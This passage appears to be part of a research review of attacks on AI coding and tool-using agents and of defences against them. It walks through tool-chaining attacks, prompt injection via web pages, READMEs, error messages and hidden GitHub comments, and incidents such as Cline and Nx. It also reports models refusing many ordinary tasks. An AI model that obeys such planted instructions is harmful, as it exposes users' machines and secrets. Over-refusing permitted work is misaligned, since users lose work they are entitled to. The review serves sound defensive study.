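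Individually, 651 skills had no forbidden combination. They form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 22.25 per cent of these. Most of the warnings were false, partly because the program matches text and can count a mention of a capability as the capability itself. After a person checked 200 examples with help from two language models, the team estimated that 18.2 per cent of the warnings were real risks. That corresponds to at most about 7 per cent of all pairs.

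Each of the other 869 skills already had a forbidden combination on its own, though this count is subject to the same false alarms. A user who installs several skills may therefore give an agent every capability an attack needs through just one of them. A general command shell can do the same for a coding agent.

An agent's installed skills determine which actions it can take, but whether it takes a harmful one depends on the model. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same explicit request to download and run a file, varying only the installed skills. They judged compliance from the models' replies and did not let the models run anything. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that supplied the necessary capabilities, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. In a separate test with working tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the complete sequence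 in all nine trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Adding harmless skills raised the rate of unsafe actions by an average of 10.3 percentage points across five models. The effect was stronger when a skill matched the task and contained step-by-step guidance. This may explain why the results differ, since downloading and running a file takes only two familiar commands, so a skill adds little, but it can help more with a longer harmful task.

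### Harmful sequences of harmless requests

A hostile user can also spread a harmful goal over several requests. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and later to clear out all compressed files. Each request sounds reasonable, but the third destroys the last copy.

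STAC, short for sequential tool attack chaining, generates such attacks automatically:

1. One model plans two to six tool calls, of which only the last does harm.
2. Another runs the calls in a test environment and corrects any that fail.
3. A third writes user requests that would lead naturally to the earlier calls.
4. The agent under test receives this conversation as a record of what it has already done. The attacker then has up to three turns to get it to make the final call.

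Across 483 cases, the attacks succeeded against eight agents 91.2 per cent of the time on average. Success rates ranged from 77.8 per cent for Magistral Small to 95.0 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

Much of this success did not depend on the sequence. In a subset of 390 cases, a single request for the final goal succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for the full attack, so the earlier conversation added about 22 percentage points. That conversation was invented, so the experiment does not show that the agents would have agreed to every earlier step. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked, which may have affected the scores.

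Most of the cases used simulated tools, and the attacker knew what data the environment contained. When Li and colleagues switched to real MCP servers for files and web browsing, the attacker had to find out what data was there during the attack. Success against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5 per cent with a prepared attack sequence and 12.5 per cent without one. The comparison between prepared and improvised attacks covers only 32 tasks, so the difference is about seven successful attacks.

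*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method so that the attacker revises each request in response to the agent. Its 644-case benchmark compares tool chaining with four other multi-turn attacks, including persuasion, in which the user talks the agent into the harmful task, and injection, in which the instructions arrive through the agent's tools.

| Model | Tool chaining | Persuasion | Injection |
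|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 78.1% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 59.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90.4% | 53.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

Before the tests, the researchers confirmed that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the harmful tasks when acting as a monitor. As an agent, the same model completed 94.6 per cent of the tool-chaining attacks, so it rarely recognised a harmful goal split into steps, even though it did so when the goal was stated outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every injection but was still vulnerable to chaining. The table's columns are not perfectly comparable, because chaining attacks could take up to 20 turns and persuasion attacks only seven. Newer models have replaced those in the table.

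Reminding an agent to be careful helped less against chaining than against persuasion. With a safety reminder in Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions, persuasion attacks succeeded 6.9 per cent of the time and chaining attacks 57.9 per cent. In the STAC study, telling GPT-4.1 to consider the whole conversation before each tool call cut the attacker's success rate on the first turn from 87.4 to 58.6 per cent, but the rate rose back to 86.7 per cent by the third turn.

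In both studies' chaining attacks, the user is the attacker. This setup matches cases where someone has stolen an account, or where a shared agent has more access rights than the user instructing it.

### Passing a task to an agent that can run code

Some systems divide work among several agents. One reads web pages, another opens files and a third runs code, while an orchestrator decides which acts next. This separation looks useful because the agent that reads a hostile page cannot execute anything.

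*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how the separation between the agent that reads files and the agent that runs code fails. A malicious file contains a fake error message claiming that the file must be run before it can be read. The reading agent reports this message, and the orchestrator accepts it as fact and asks the code agent to run the file. Each agent does its usual job, but together they run an attacker's code. This is another confused deputy problem, because the orchestrator trusts the attacker's request when it arrives in the reading agent's report.

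The team tested three open-source frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, all now obsolete. A hostile web page led to code execution in 45 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the orchestrator, while standard prompt injections almost never worked. These averages need some caution because at least one of the paper's figures must be wrong. It gives an average of 58 per cent for one arrangement, although the rates for the four models range from 60 to 100 per cent.

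The agents in that arrangement took turns in a fixed order, so the attacker could not change which agent acted next, but the hostile code still ran. Fixing the order therefore gives little protection if an agent can execute the previous agent's output as code.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler system with 18 models. One agent answered questions from a collection of documents and could ask a second agent to use a terminal. One document contained a hidden command, which the first agent passed on and the second executed. All 18 models were vulnerable in this arrangement, compared with 15 when a single agent had both the documents and the terminal.

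The 100 per cent figure is not an attack success rate. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked. Even a model that ran the command only 10 per cent of the time would have a chance of

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 per cent

of earning that label, if the attempts were independent.

Three models never ran the command when they found it in a document but ran it in the two-agent system. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. A simpler possible explanation is that the second agent was following its role with too little information to see the danger. Its only job was to execute what the first agent sent, and it received the command without the suspicious document around it.

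### How far the parallel with memory attacks holds

Shah and Kathrotia compare tool chains to return-oriented programming (ROP). The developer's own tools take the place of gadgets, and a request takes the place of the list of addresses. Both techniques get past a defence that looks only for new or malicious code, because every part they reuse is legitimate.

The attack also resembles JIT spraying, because the attacker's data survives translation into executable form. In the two-agent experiment, text in a document passed through a model and became a terminal command. Constant blinding defends against JIT spraying by disguising the attacker's bytes. It has no counterpart here, because the attacker depends on the meaning of the text, which a model has to preserve to be useful.

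The parallel is weaker for reliability. A gadget does the same thing every time the processor runs it, whereas a model chooses each step and may refuse, misunderstand or stop early. If each of four steps had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the whole chain would have only about a 66 per cent chance. But a ROP chain with one wrong address usually crashes, while a model can notice that a step has failed and try another way. The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly where anything is. Renaming tools or moving files would probably achieve much less than randomising memory addresses does, because the model can read the new names.

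ROP also needs a memory bug, which developers can fix. An attack on an agent only needs to get a request to the model, through a prompt injection or a plausible work order, so there may be no faulty code to fix.

The lack of a fixed control-flow graph matters most for defence, because control-flow integrity relies on one. The right sequence of tool calls for a general-purpose agent depends on what the user wants. Reading a report and posting it is correct if the report contains test results but leaks secrets if it contains passwords, even though the calls and their order are the same. A rule about the order of calls can't distinguish these cases, so CompGuard has to account for where the data came from.

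Developers of narrower applications have more options. A program that only totals invoices can read the file, extract the numbers and add them up in that order every time, and its harness can reject any other call. The harness would still have to check what passes between the steps, since the agents that took turns in a fixed order also ran hostile code.

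## Case reports and field measurements

The tool chains in the previous section ran in test environments, mostly with invented secrets. This section covers security researchers' attacks on released products and companies' accounts of real break-ins. These cases show what can happen to a product, or what has happened to its users, but not how often. Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring frequency by searching public text for instructions aimed at AI systems.

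### Demonstrations on released products

In 2025, Johann Rehberger used a single web page to take over the coding agent OpenHands, as he describes in *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He asked the agent only to load the page, which contained instructions to download and run a program. The agent followed them, which gave Rehberger's server control of the agent's machine. He had written the page for an earlier demonstration against an Anthropic agent and changed only the program it delivered.

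The attack works only if the agent opens the hostile page, but coding agents often search the web and follow links. All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands, tells users to run the local version in a container. The malware can then reach only what is inside the container, although that includes the project's code and any keys stored with it. Rehberger reported the problem on 13 March 2025, and the company acknowledged it on 30 March after he had followed up twice. It did not reply to his inquiry in June, and he published in August.

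The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, attacked agents while they checked code for security flaws. Its researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5, all of which now have successors. They took geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, and added a malicious program and a script that launches it. They also added a note to the README that recommended the script as a security check, and a decoy that made the program look like a checking tool.

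The researchers then asked each agent to perform security testing on the library. Each agent read the README, inspected the script and ran it, which started the malicious program on the host machine. Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review mode, and neither product's classifier stopped the attack. The researchers had designed the files for Claude Code, but the same files worked on Codex.

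An attacker would first have to get such files into a library that someone wants to check, either as its maintainer or by breaking into the project. Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks that used a project's configuration files. A README is harder to restrict because an agent has to read it to understand the project.

AI Now argues that such weaknesses may cancel out the benefits of using AI for defence. The exploit better supports the narrower conclusion that an agent should not run unfamiliar code on a machine that holds anything valuable. A human tester who ran the recommended script would have started the same malicious program.

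In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, attacked Claude Code with a repository that did not contain the final hostile command. In their demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installs the project's package and tries to use it, but the package stops with an error message containing the command to initialise it. Claude Code runs the command, which starts a set-up script.

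The script fetches a short piece of text from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, where domain owners can also publish text, and runs it as a command. In the demonstration, the command gave the attacker an interactive shell with the developer's privileges, including access to any keys and passwords in the environment. The developer saw only two lines of ordinary set-up messages. An attacker could change the command at any time by editing the DNS record, without touching the repository.

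This attack and the hostile web service that Fu and colleagues tested both rely on the agent treating the fix in an error message as part of its job. Hall and Engelbrecht report neither a success rate nor a response from Anthropic. They also exaggerate how well the attack hides, because the repository contains the line of code that downloads text and executes it. SecurityWeek repeats their point that the payload is never in the repository, but a reviewer or scanner could flag that line without knowing what the text will contain. Hall and Engelbrecht's proposed remedy depends on finding such lines, because they want agents to show the user what a set-up command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads.

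Some settings in Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, contain commands, such as tasks that start when the user opens a project folder. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), Kiro's file-writing tool did not adequately protect these settings before version 0.11. An attacker who planted instructions in text that Kiro read could therefore have it add a command to the settings, and the editor would run that command when the user next opened the folder. Limiting the agent's use of the terminal would not have prevented this attack, because the agent only had to write a file.

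AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11, said there was no workaround for older versions, and credited the security company Cymulate. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists severity scores of 8.8 and 8.6 under different versions of CVSS.

AWS had responded to earlier reports by Rehberger about its coding assistants Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) explains that those attacks required an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file, using commands that could run without confirmation. These conditions limit the attack less than they may seem to, because people use coding agents to read files in projects they don't know well.

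### Execution without an injected instruction

The instruction is less obvious in each successive case. Rehberger used a page to tell OpenHands directly to run a program, AI Now recommended a script in a README, and the error message in the 0DIN repository described a normal set-up step. In August 2026, Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Code in which the agent followed no hostile instruction.

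Willison describes an attack in which Claude Code downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs an innocuous Python program. One of the unpacked files has the same name as a module in Python's standard library. When a program imports a module, Python searches a list of folders, normally starting with the one that contains the program, so it finds the attacker's file first and executes it. The program works as written, and the agent's command doesn't name the malicious file.

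Willison first called this prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never obeyed an instruction from the website, and renamed it a "confused environment attack". The agent chose a reasonable command, but the attacker had changed what that command would do. Many human developers could make the same mistake, since this kind of name substitution is older than coding agents. An agent increases the risk because it may unpack and run files many times a day unsupervised.

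Such an attack contains no hostile instructions for a detector to find, and training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not directly help. Rehberger's claimed success rate of 80 per cent doesn't contradict Anthropic's report of no successful injections in 720 attempts, because the two results concern different kinds of attack. Auto mode's classifier allowed the hostile code to start and, in a few runs, blocked Claude's attempts to stop it.

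Like the browser exploits, these demonstrations prove only that an attack can work on the version tested. Researchers choose the product, often adjust the attack until it works, and rarely publish unsuccessful attempts, so even a long list of demonstrations is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would fail.

### The Cline compromise

Very few public incidents involve an outsider using text to get someone else's agent to run harmful code. The clearest happened in February 2026 to Cline, the company that makes the coding agent of the same name.

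Cline used a Claude-based agent to sort new GitHub issues. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this agent between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026 to compromise Cline's releases. Willison (2026) explains the design error. The workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue, put the issue's title in the agent's prompt, and let the agent run shell commands. An attacker could therefore write a title that led the agent to run a command the attacker chose.

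The issue-sorting workflow was separate from the workflows that published Cline's software and held the credentials to do so. But an attacker could use the issue-sorting workflow to tamper with the cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later runs. The nightly release workflows then used the altered files, which exposed their credentials. Those credentials gave the same rights as the ones for full releases.

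On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was a script that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The package was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline then released a clean version and revoked the credential, and that the company had seen no malicious behaviour from the package. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

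*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker noticed Khan's public test of the flaw before he announced it, then used prompt injection against the issue-sorting agent to steal the credentials. If so, a stolen credential still worked eight days after the period in which Khan says the flaw was exploitable.

The confirmed damage is modest for an attack that could have delivered malware to millions of developers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), citing the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, since one machine or automated build system can download a package repeatedly.

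### Nx and the victims' own AI tools

An earlier attack did far more damage, but the AI tools it used caused little of it. Nx, a set of tools for building software, is installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on the npm registry for four hours. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to a pull request whose title contained shell commands. A GitHub workflow inserted the title into a script without cleaning it, so the commands ran. This conventional command injection involved no model, and it eventually gave the attackers Nx's publishing credential.

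The malicious packages ran a script during installation. It collected passwords and access tokens, then published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line tools on the machine. If it found any, it started them with their permission checks turned off and asked them to search for sensitive files.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that helped victims, describes the damage in three phases. The first leaked the secrets of more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 secrets that investigators verified. In the second, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. In the third, they used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

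The AI search succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. Only about half the victims had any of the three tools, and some installations did not work. Claude refused almost a quarter of its requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the current project stopped a similar share of its searches. In many other cases, a tool searched only the Nx folder and returned harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets among 20,000 leaked files. If this count and the figure of 2,000 verified secrets cover the same victims, the AI tools supplied less than a twentieth of those secrets.

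The attackers also changed their request to the AI tools at least twice during the attack. One version claimed to come from an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

The Nx attack is only partly a case of steered execution. The attackers directed what the victims' agents ran, but their script was already running with the victims' privileges when it started the agents. The script could have searched the files itself, so using the agents saved the attackers some programming but gave them no new access. After the attack, Nx stopped using long-lived publishing credentials and began requiring a person to approve each release.

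### Attempts without confirmed damage

A month before the Nx attack, an intruder added a hostile prompt to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the intruder used a GitHub token with overly broad permissions to commit malicious code, which Amazon automatically included in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) says the prompt was designed to make the agent erase data.

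The attack failed because the intruder's code contained a syntax error. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling the Amazon Q agent. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems, withdrew the version and released a clean one. The figure of more than 964,000 installations in news reports is the total since the extension first became available, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0. The case shows that hostile instructions can pass through a large company's release process, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done with them.

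In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added text telling coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to AI Now, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The case counts as an attempt because there is no confirmed account of lost work.

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups the Nx and Amazon Q cases with LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025. Such malware sends prompts to a model and runs the output on the victim's machine. With LameHug, however, the attacker's own program requests the commands, so the attacker has no trusted system to mislead.

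Cline is therefore the only one of these incidents in which the evidence points to an outsider's text making a victim's agent run commands that the outsider could not otherwise have run. One case is not enough to estimate how often such attacks are tried or succeed, because nobody knows how many people tried to exploit the Cline workflow during the 50 days it was vulnerable, or how many other projects had similar workflows that attackers ignored. Conspicuous attacks are also more likely to become public, because an unwanted program on thousands of machines attracts attention, while a stolen key may never be traced to an agent.

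### Hidden instructions on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for text that agents can read but people normally can't see. The source of a GitHub issue or pull request can contain comments that don't appear on the page, and agents usually receive the source.

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million items. They added about 48 million more from an archive that reaches back to August 2025 and includes comments and reviews. One language model screened the hidden text, and a stronger model checked what the first flagged. A program then removed text that GitHub had copied from a project's standard forms, which accounted for 60 per cent of the remaining items. The researchers manually reviewed the 5,251 items that were left and kept 2,281, or 16 per million items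 searched.

Most of these messages were harmless:

| Use of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks for its code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting agents | 345 | 15% | A form asks agents not to fill in the part meant for a person |
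| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A false notice tells an agent to reveal its access token |

Coordination messages also accounted for most of the growth in hidden messages. Between June and September, hidden messages rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, while coordination messages rose from 1.9 to 10.1. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. An unusual rise in hidden instructions is therefore poor evidence of a rise in attacks.

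Anyone who can comment on an issue can copy a project's message format, and 47 of the harmless messages recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. If an agent accepted an imitation of one of these messages without checking who posted it, an outsider could approve their own change. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the projects make this check, and they found no attack that copied a format already in use.

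### What the 43 attacks tried to do

The researchers counted a message as an attack if it was meant to make another party's agent act against that party. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do something else for the attacker's benefit, and eight to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling it that an issue had already passed review.

One attacker hid a comment in an ordinary-looking bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The attacker addressed it to the agent that looks for duplicate issues, named the shell tool that agent uses, and asked the agent to store its access token in disguised form where a later step might reveal it. Nine of the 43 attacks mentioned such internal names, so those attackers had probably studied the target's workflow first.

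In another case, a player tried to plant a flaw in generated code. The owner of a small game bot used a coding agent to add features that players requested. One request included a hidden instruction to make the new command give the requester a million points whenever someone used it, and to keep this secret during review.

The overall rate was about one attack per 3.3 million items, but a particular agent's exposure could be very different from this average. Most projects received no attacks, while nineteen of the attacks targeted projects belonging to six large technology organisations. Gemini CLI's repository received four within about 7,300 consecutive item numbers, or roughly one in 2,000. An agent that automatically reads every new issue there would have encountered all four.

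The number of independent attackers is also smaller than 43. One account filed 11 of the attacks as issues in its own repositories on the same day, telling any agent that worked on them to promote the account. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still counted these six because such services can receive real secrets, and the target can't tell whether a researcher or a thief is collecting them.

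Manual review was very important because real attacks were so rare. The stronger language model labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 were real, and it put the other 11 real attacks in a different category. Without the review, the study would have reported about 24 times the actual number of attacks and still missed a quarter of the real ones.

In November 2026, 34 of the 43 posted attacks were still online and unchanged, some of them in issues that the maintainers had closed. Only one target project had removed an attack.

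### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo also gave the 43 attacks to five current models, each with a short description of the targeted agent's role and four imitation tools. They recorded the actions each model requested but did not carry them out. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied with eight attacks (19 per cent), seven of them against agents that sort issues. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, complied with none.

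Each model was tested only once on each attack. No successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, and the near-identical attacks from one account make the test even less informative. The refusals would also have stopped the agent from doing its legitimate work in the 22 of 43 runs where Opus 5.5 returned no answer.

The replay does not measure how many of the attacks succeeded on GitHub, because the real agents may have used older models, other instructions or stricter permissions. Small models still deserve attention because they are a natural choice for tasks that run on every new issue.

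The search also did not look for attacks in visible text, source code or rule files, and its coverage of comments was limited. It would have missed the Cline attack, because the instruction was in a visible issue title. It would also have missed the Nx attack, because Nakibly and Babo excluded attacks on automated workflows that do not use an AI agent. The count of 43 is therefore a minimum for GitHub.

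### Instructions on web pages

Coding agents also read ordinary websites, some of which contain instructions aimed at AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), by Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, found about 15,300 instances of such instructions in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one in 78,000. Most came from a small set of recurring templates, with many rare variants. A person can add such text to a site by copying a template, so the number of pages does not show how many people wrote their own instructions.

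Nakibly and Babo report that people wrote these pages for several reasons, including disrupting AI systems, protecting content, manipulating reputations and identifying bots. A site owner who tells AI systems not to copy an article is using the same technique as an attacker, but is not trying to run code on anyone's machine. The total is therefore not a count of pages that might take over a coding agent.

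The overall rates on the web and on GitHub are close, at about 13 and 16 per million, but they measure different things. Two-thirds of the GitHub messages came from projects addressing their own agents, and attacks on GitHub amount to only 0.3 per million. The search methods also differed, since the web study began with a list of 3,963 phrases and other indicators, whereas the GitHub study looked for hidden text regardless of wording. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar phrase list on a month of GitHub data, 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it.

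## Tests of defences

An organisation whose agent reads every new issue can't choose who writes them, so it needs a defence even if attacks are rare. Some defences try to make the model recognise an attack and refuse. Others assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and limit what the model can do when that happens. A defence must also let the agent finish its work, but many studies measure only how many attacks it stops.

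### Training the model

Model developers can fine-tune a model to give the user's instructions priority over text it retrieves. This protects every application built on the model without extra work by application developers. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect, because they rarely get the same model with and without the training. They can only compare different models under the same attacks.

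*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares models on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, chat, banking and travel tools, adapted so that several agents share the work. Each model faced 949 tasks with planted instructions. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against the newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Training is a likely reason for the improvement, though the models differ in many other ways. Attacks also rarely succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2.1 per cent), but it completed only 27.8 per cent of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks.

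The attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result should not be taken as evidence of general immunity. They cite a large public competition in which participants could adapt their attacks and found some that worked against every frontier model tested.

Caution can also reduce the number of tasks a model completes. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, which contained no attack. The paper suggests that the model may have recognised a well-known security benchmark, in which case real users would see fewer refusals. It also reports that Fable 5 completed 69.1 per cent of these tasks without further defences. The two figures cannot come from the same runs, so the refusals probably include runs with the defences described below.

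### Security instructions in the prompt

A company that rents a model through a vendor's interface can't retrain it but can set the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each session. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a security policy of up to 10,000 characters to that prompt. A language model writes the policy, either by listing the commands, file paths and behaviours found in known attacks or by drawing general principles from runs in which an unprotected agent did something harmful.

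The policies were tested with six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. Half the cases were used to write the policies and the other half to test them. The table shows the average success rate of requests to execute something harmful.

| Scope of the policy | Written from known attacks | Written from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| All kinds of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
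| A group of related attacks | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| One kind of attack | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The best results require the operator to know before the session which kind of attack will come. A general-purpose agent would need the broad policy, which did about as well as Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests, under which 42.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. GPT-oss-120B also lowers the average. With the broad policy written from failures, attacks succeeded 7.4 per cent of the time against GPT-oss-120B and 46.7 per cent against the other five models. GPT-oss-120B refused almost nothing and most of its attempts failed, so its low rate is poor evidence that the policy helped it to recognise attacks.

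Some of the weakness of the broad policies comes from how the model merged its notes. When Wu and colleagues instead pasted the policies for single attacks together and cut the result to the same length, the success rate for a group of related attacks fell from 36.2 to 26.5 per cent. The model's merged versions had lost specific rules about dangerous commands and paths.

Rewording the requests reduced the protection. When the request was wrapped in a role-play scenario, the success rate against the broad policy written from failures rose to 47.8 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent against Llama Guard 3. The rewordings were fixed, and nobody tried to write an attack designed to get around the policy. RedCode also doesn't separate instructions hidden in files from requests by the user, so the study is weak evidence about indirect injection.

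With the policies written from known attacks, agents refused on average at most 0.14 per cent of 731 ordinary programming tasks. One policy written from failures made the model Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3 per cent of them. Wu and colleagues counted only refusals and did not check whether the agents could still complete the tasks.

### Warnings in tool descriptions

Tool descriptions, which attackers can use to make an agent run commands, can also be written to discourage it from running them. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found that only 7 per cent of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers had descriptions with any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's name, description and arguments to estimate which arguments could do harm. It then adds a warning to the description and tells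 the model which requests to reject. Before each call, the model must also reconsider whether the call fits the user's intent, a step they call reflection.

The team tested this on GPT-4o, now an old model, with 792 malicious prompts based on real vulnerabilities. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
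| Generic warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning matched to the tool | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong vulnerability worked better than a generic warning and nearly as well as a warning about the right vulnerability. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model more likely to reject calls in general, which may include legitimate ones. All 792 prompts were malicious, so the results don't show how often the model would reject legitimate calls.

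The prompts used ten known jailbreak strategies, which is a weaker test than one where an attacker studies each refusal and tries again. The method also assumes an honest server, because a hostile one would write its own descriptions. The flaw itself stays in the server's code, where any attacker who gets past the model's judgement can exploit it.

### Removing or restricting the interpreter

A change to the sink, such as the arithmetic-only parser suggested for the calculator in the first section, works whatever the model outputs, because ordinary code enforces the limit. Evaluating it doesn't require an estimate of how often the model complies.

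Developers seldom remove or isolate a vulnerable feature. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repairs to vulnerable MCP servers. Developers implemented the operation more safely in 19 cases, added input sanitisation in 17, removed the feature in three and isolated it in two. Four of the 41 flaws remained exploitable after repair. In mcp-markdownify-server, for example, the developers restricted which addresses the page-conversion tool could fetch, but a user pointed out that the new check had the same weaknesses as the project it came from.

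A coding agent can't do without an interpreter, because its job is to run code. Browser makers had the same problem with JIT compilers, so they kept the compilers and restricted their output with W^X and constant blinding. A simple restriction for an agent is a list of forbidden commands. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that blocks command patterns from past supply-chain attacks, such as sending a downloaded script straight to the shell. Checking commands against such a list takes almost no compute, but it can only stop attacks that resemble the earlier ones.

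### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage from a command that nobody thought to forbid. Most of the evidence on sandboxes for agents comes from attack studies in which the target happened to have one. Isolation stopped some attacks on GitHub workflows and some delivered through plugin updates.

The same studies also show the limits of sandboxing. A sandbox doesn't protect secrets inside it, such as the credential that a GitHub workflow stored where the agent could read it. It can also have flaws, which AgentFuzz's developers used to escape from sandboxes and complete five of their exploits. And it doesn't cover generated code that a developer accepts and runs outside it.

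A strict sandbox would be an empty machine with no network access, but coding agents often need to install packages or reach a private repository. Each exception to the sandbox's limits gives an attacker a possible way to send data out. The attack studies didn't measure how many legitimate tasks would fail under stricter limits.

Newer systems try to set finer limits from within the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) controls the system calls of software-engineering agents, and *ActPlane* (2026) enforces programmable policies at the same level. CompGuard, the defence against harmful tool chains, also works at this level.

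### Permissions for each agent

CapScope limits each agent to the tool calls needed for its part of the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) illustrates why this is needed with an example in which a developer asks for failing login tests to be fixed. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. A poisoned test prints a message saying that the signing key has changed and must be replaced in a certain source file. Anyone who knows the new key can forge logins. A list of forbidden paths would probably not include the file, because it is an ordinary part of the project. A single policy for the whole task can't forbid the edit either, because fixing the tests requires permission to change source files.

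CapScope handles the request as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model sees the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run.
2. The harness turns the prediction into a fixed list of permissions and stores it outside the model's reach. No later text can extend the list.
3. When the main agent delegates a job, the new agent gets a subset of these permissions. The runner may read the tests and run them, and the patcher may edit the source.
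4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. The runner can ask to replace the key, but the harness rejects the call.

The permissions resemble the capabilities that Hardy recommended for the compiler in his "confused deputy" example, except that the model still refers to files by name and the harness checks whether it may use them.

The experiment used five small Python repair tasks, with instructions planted in five places, such as a README and the output of the tests. The instructions were to take plausible actions that the repair didn't need. Each row below summarises 75 runs with qwen3.5-flash.

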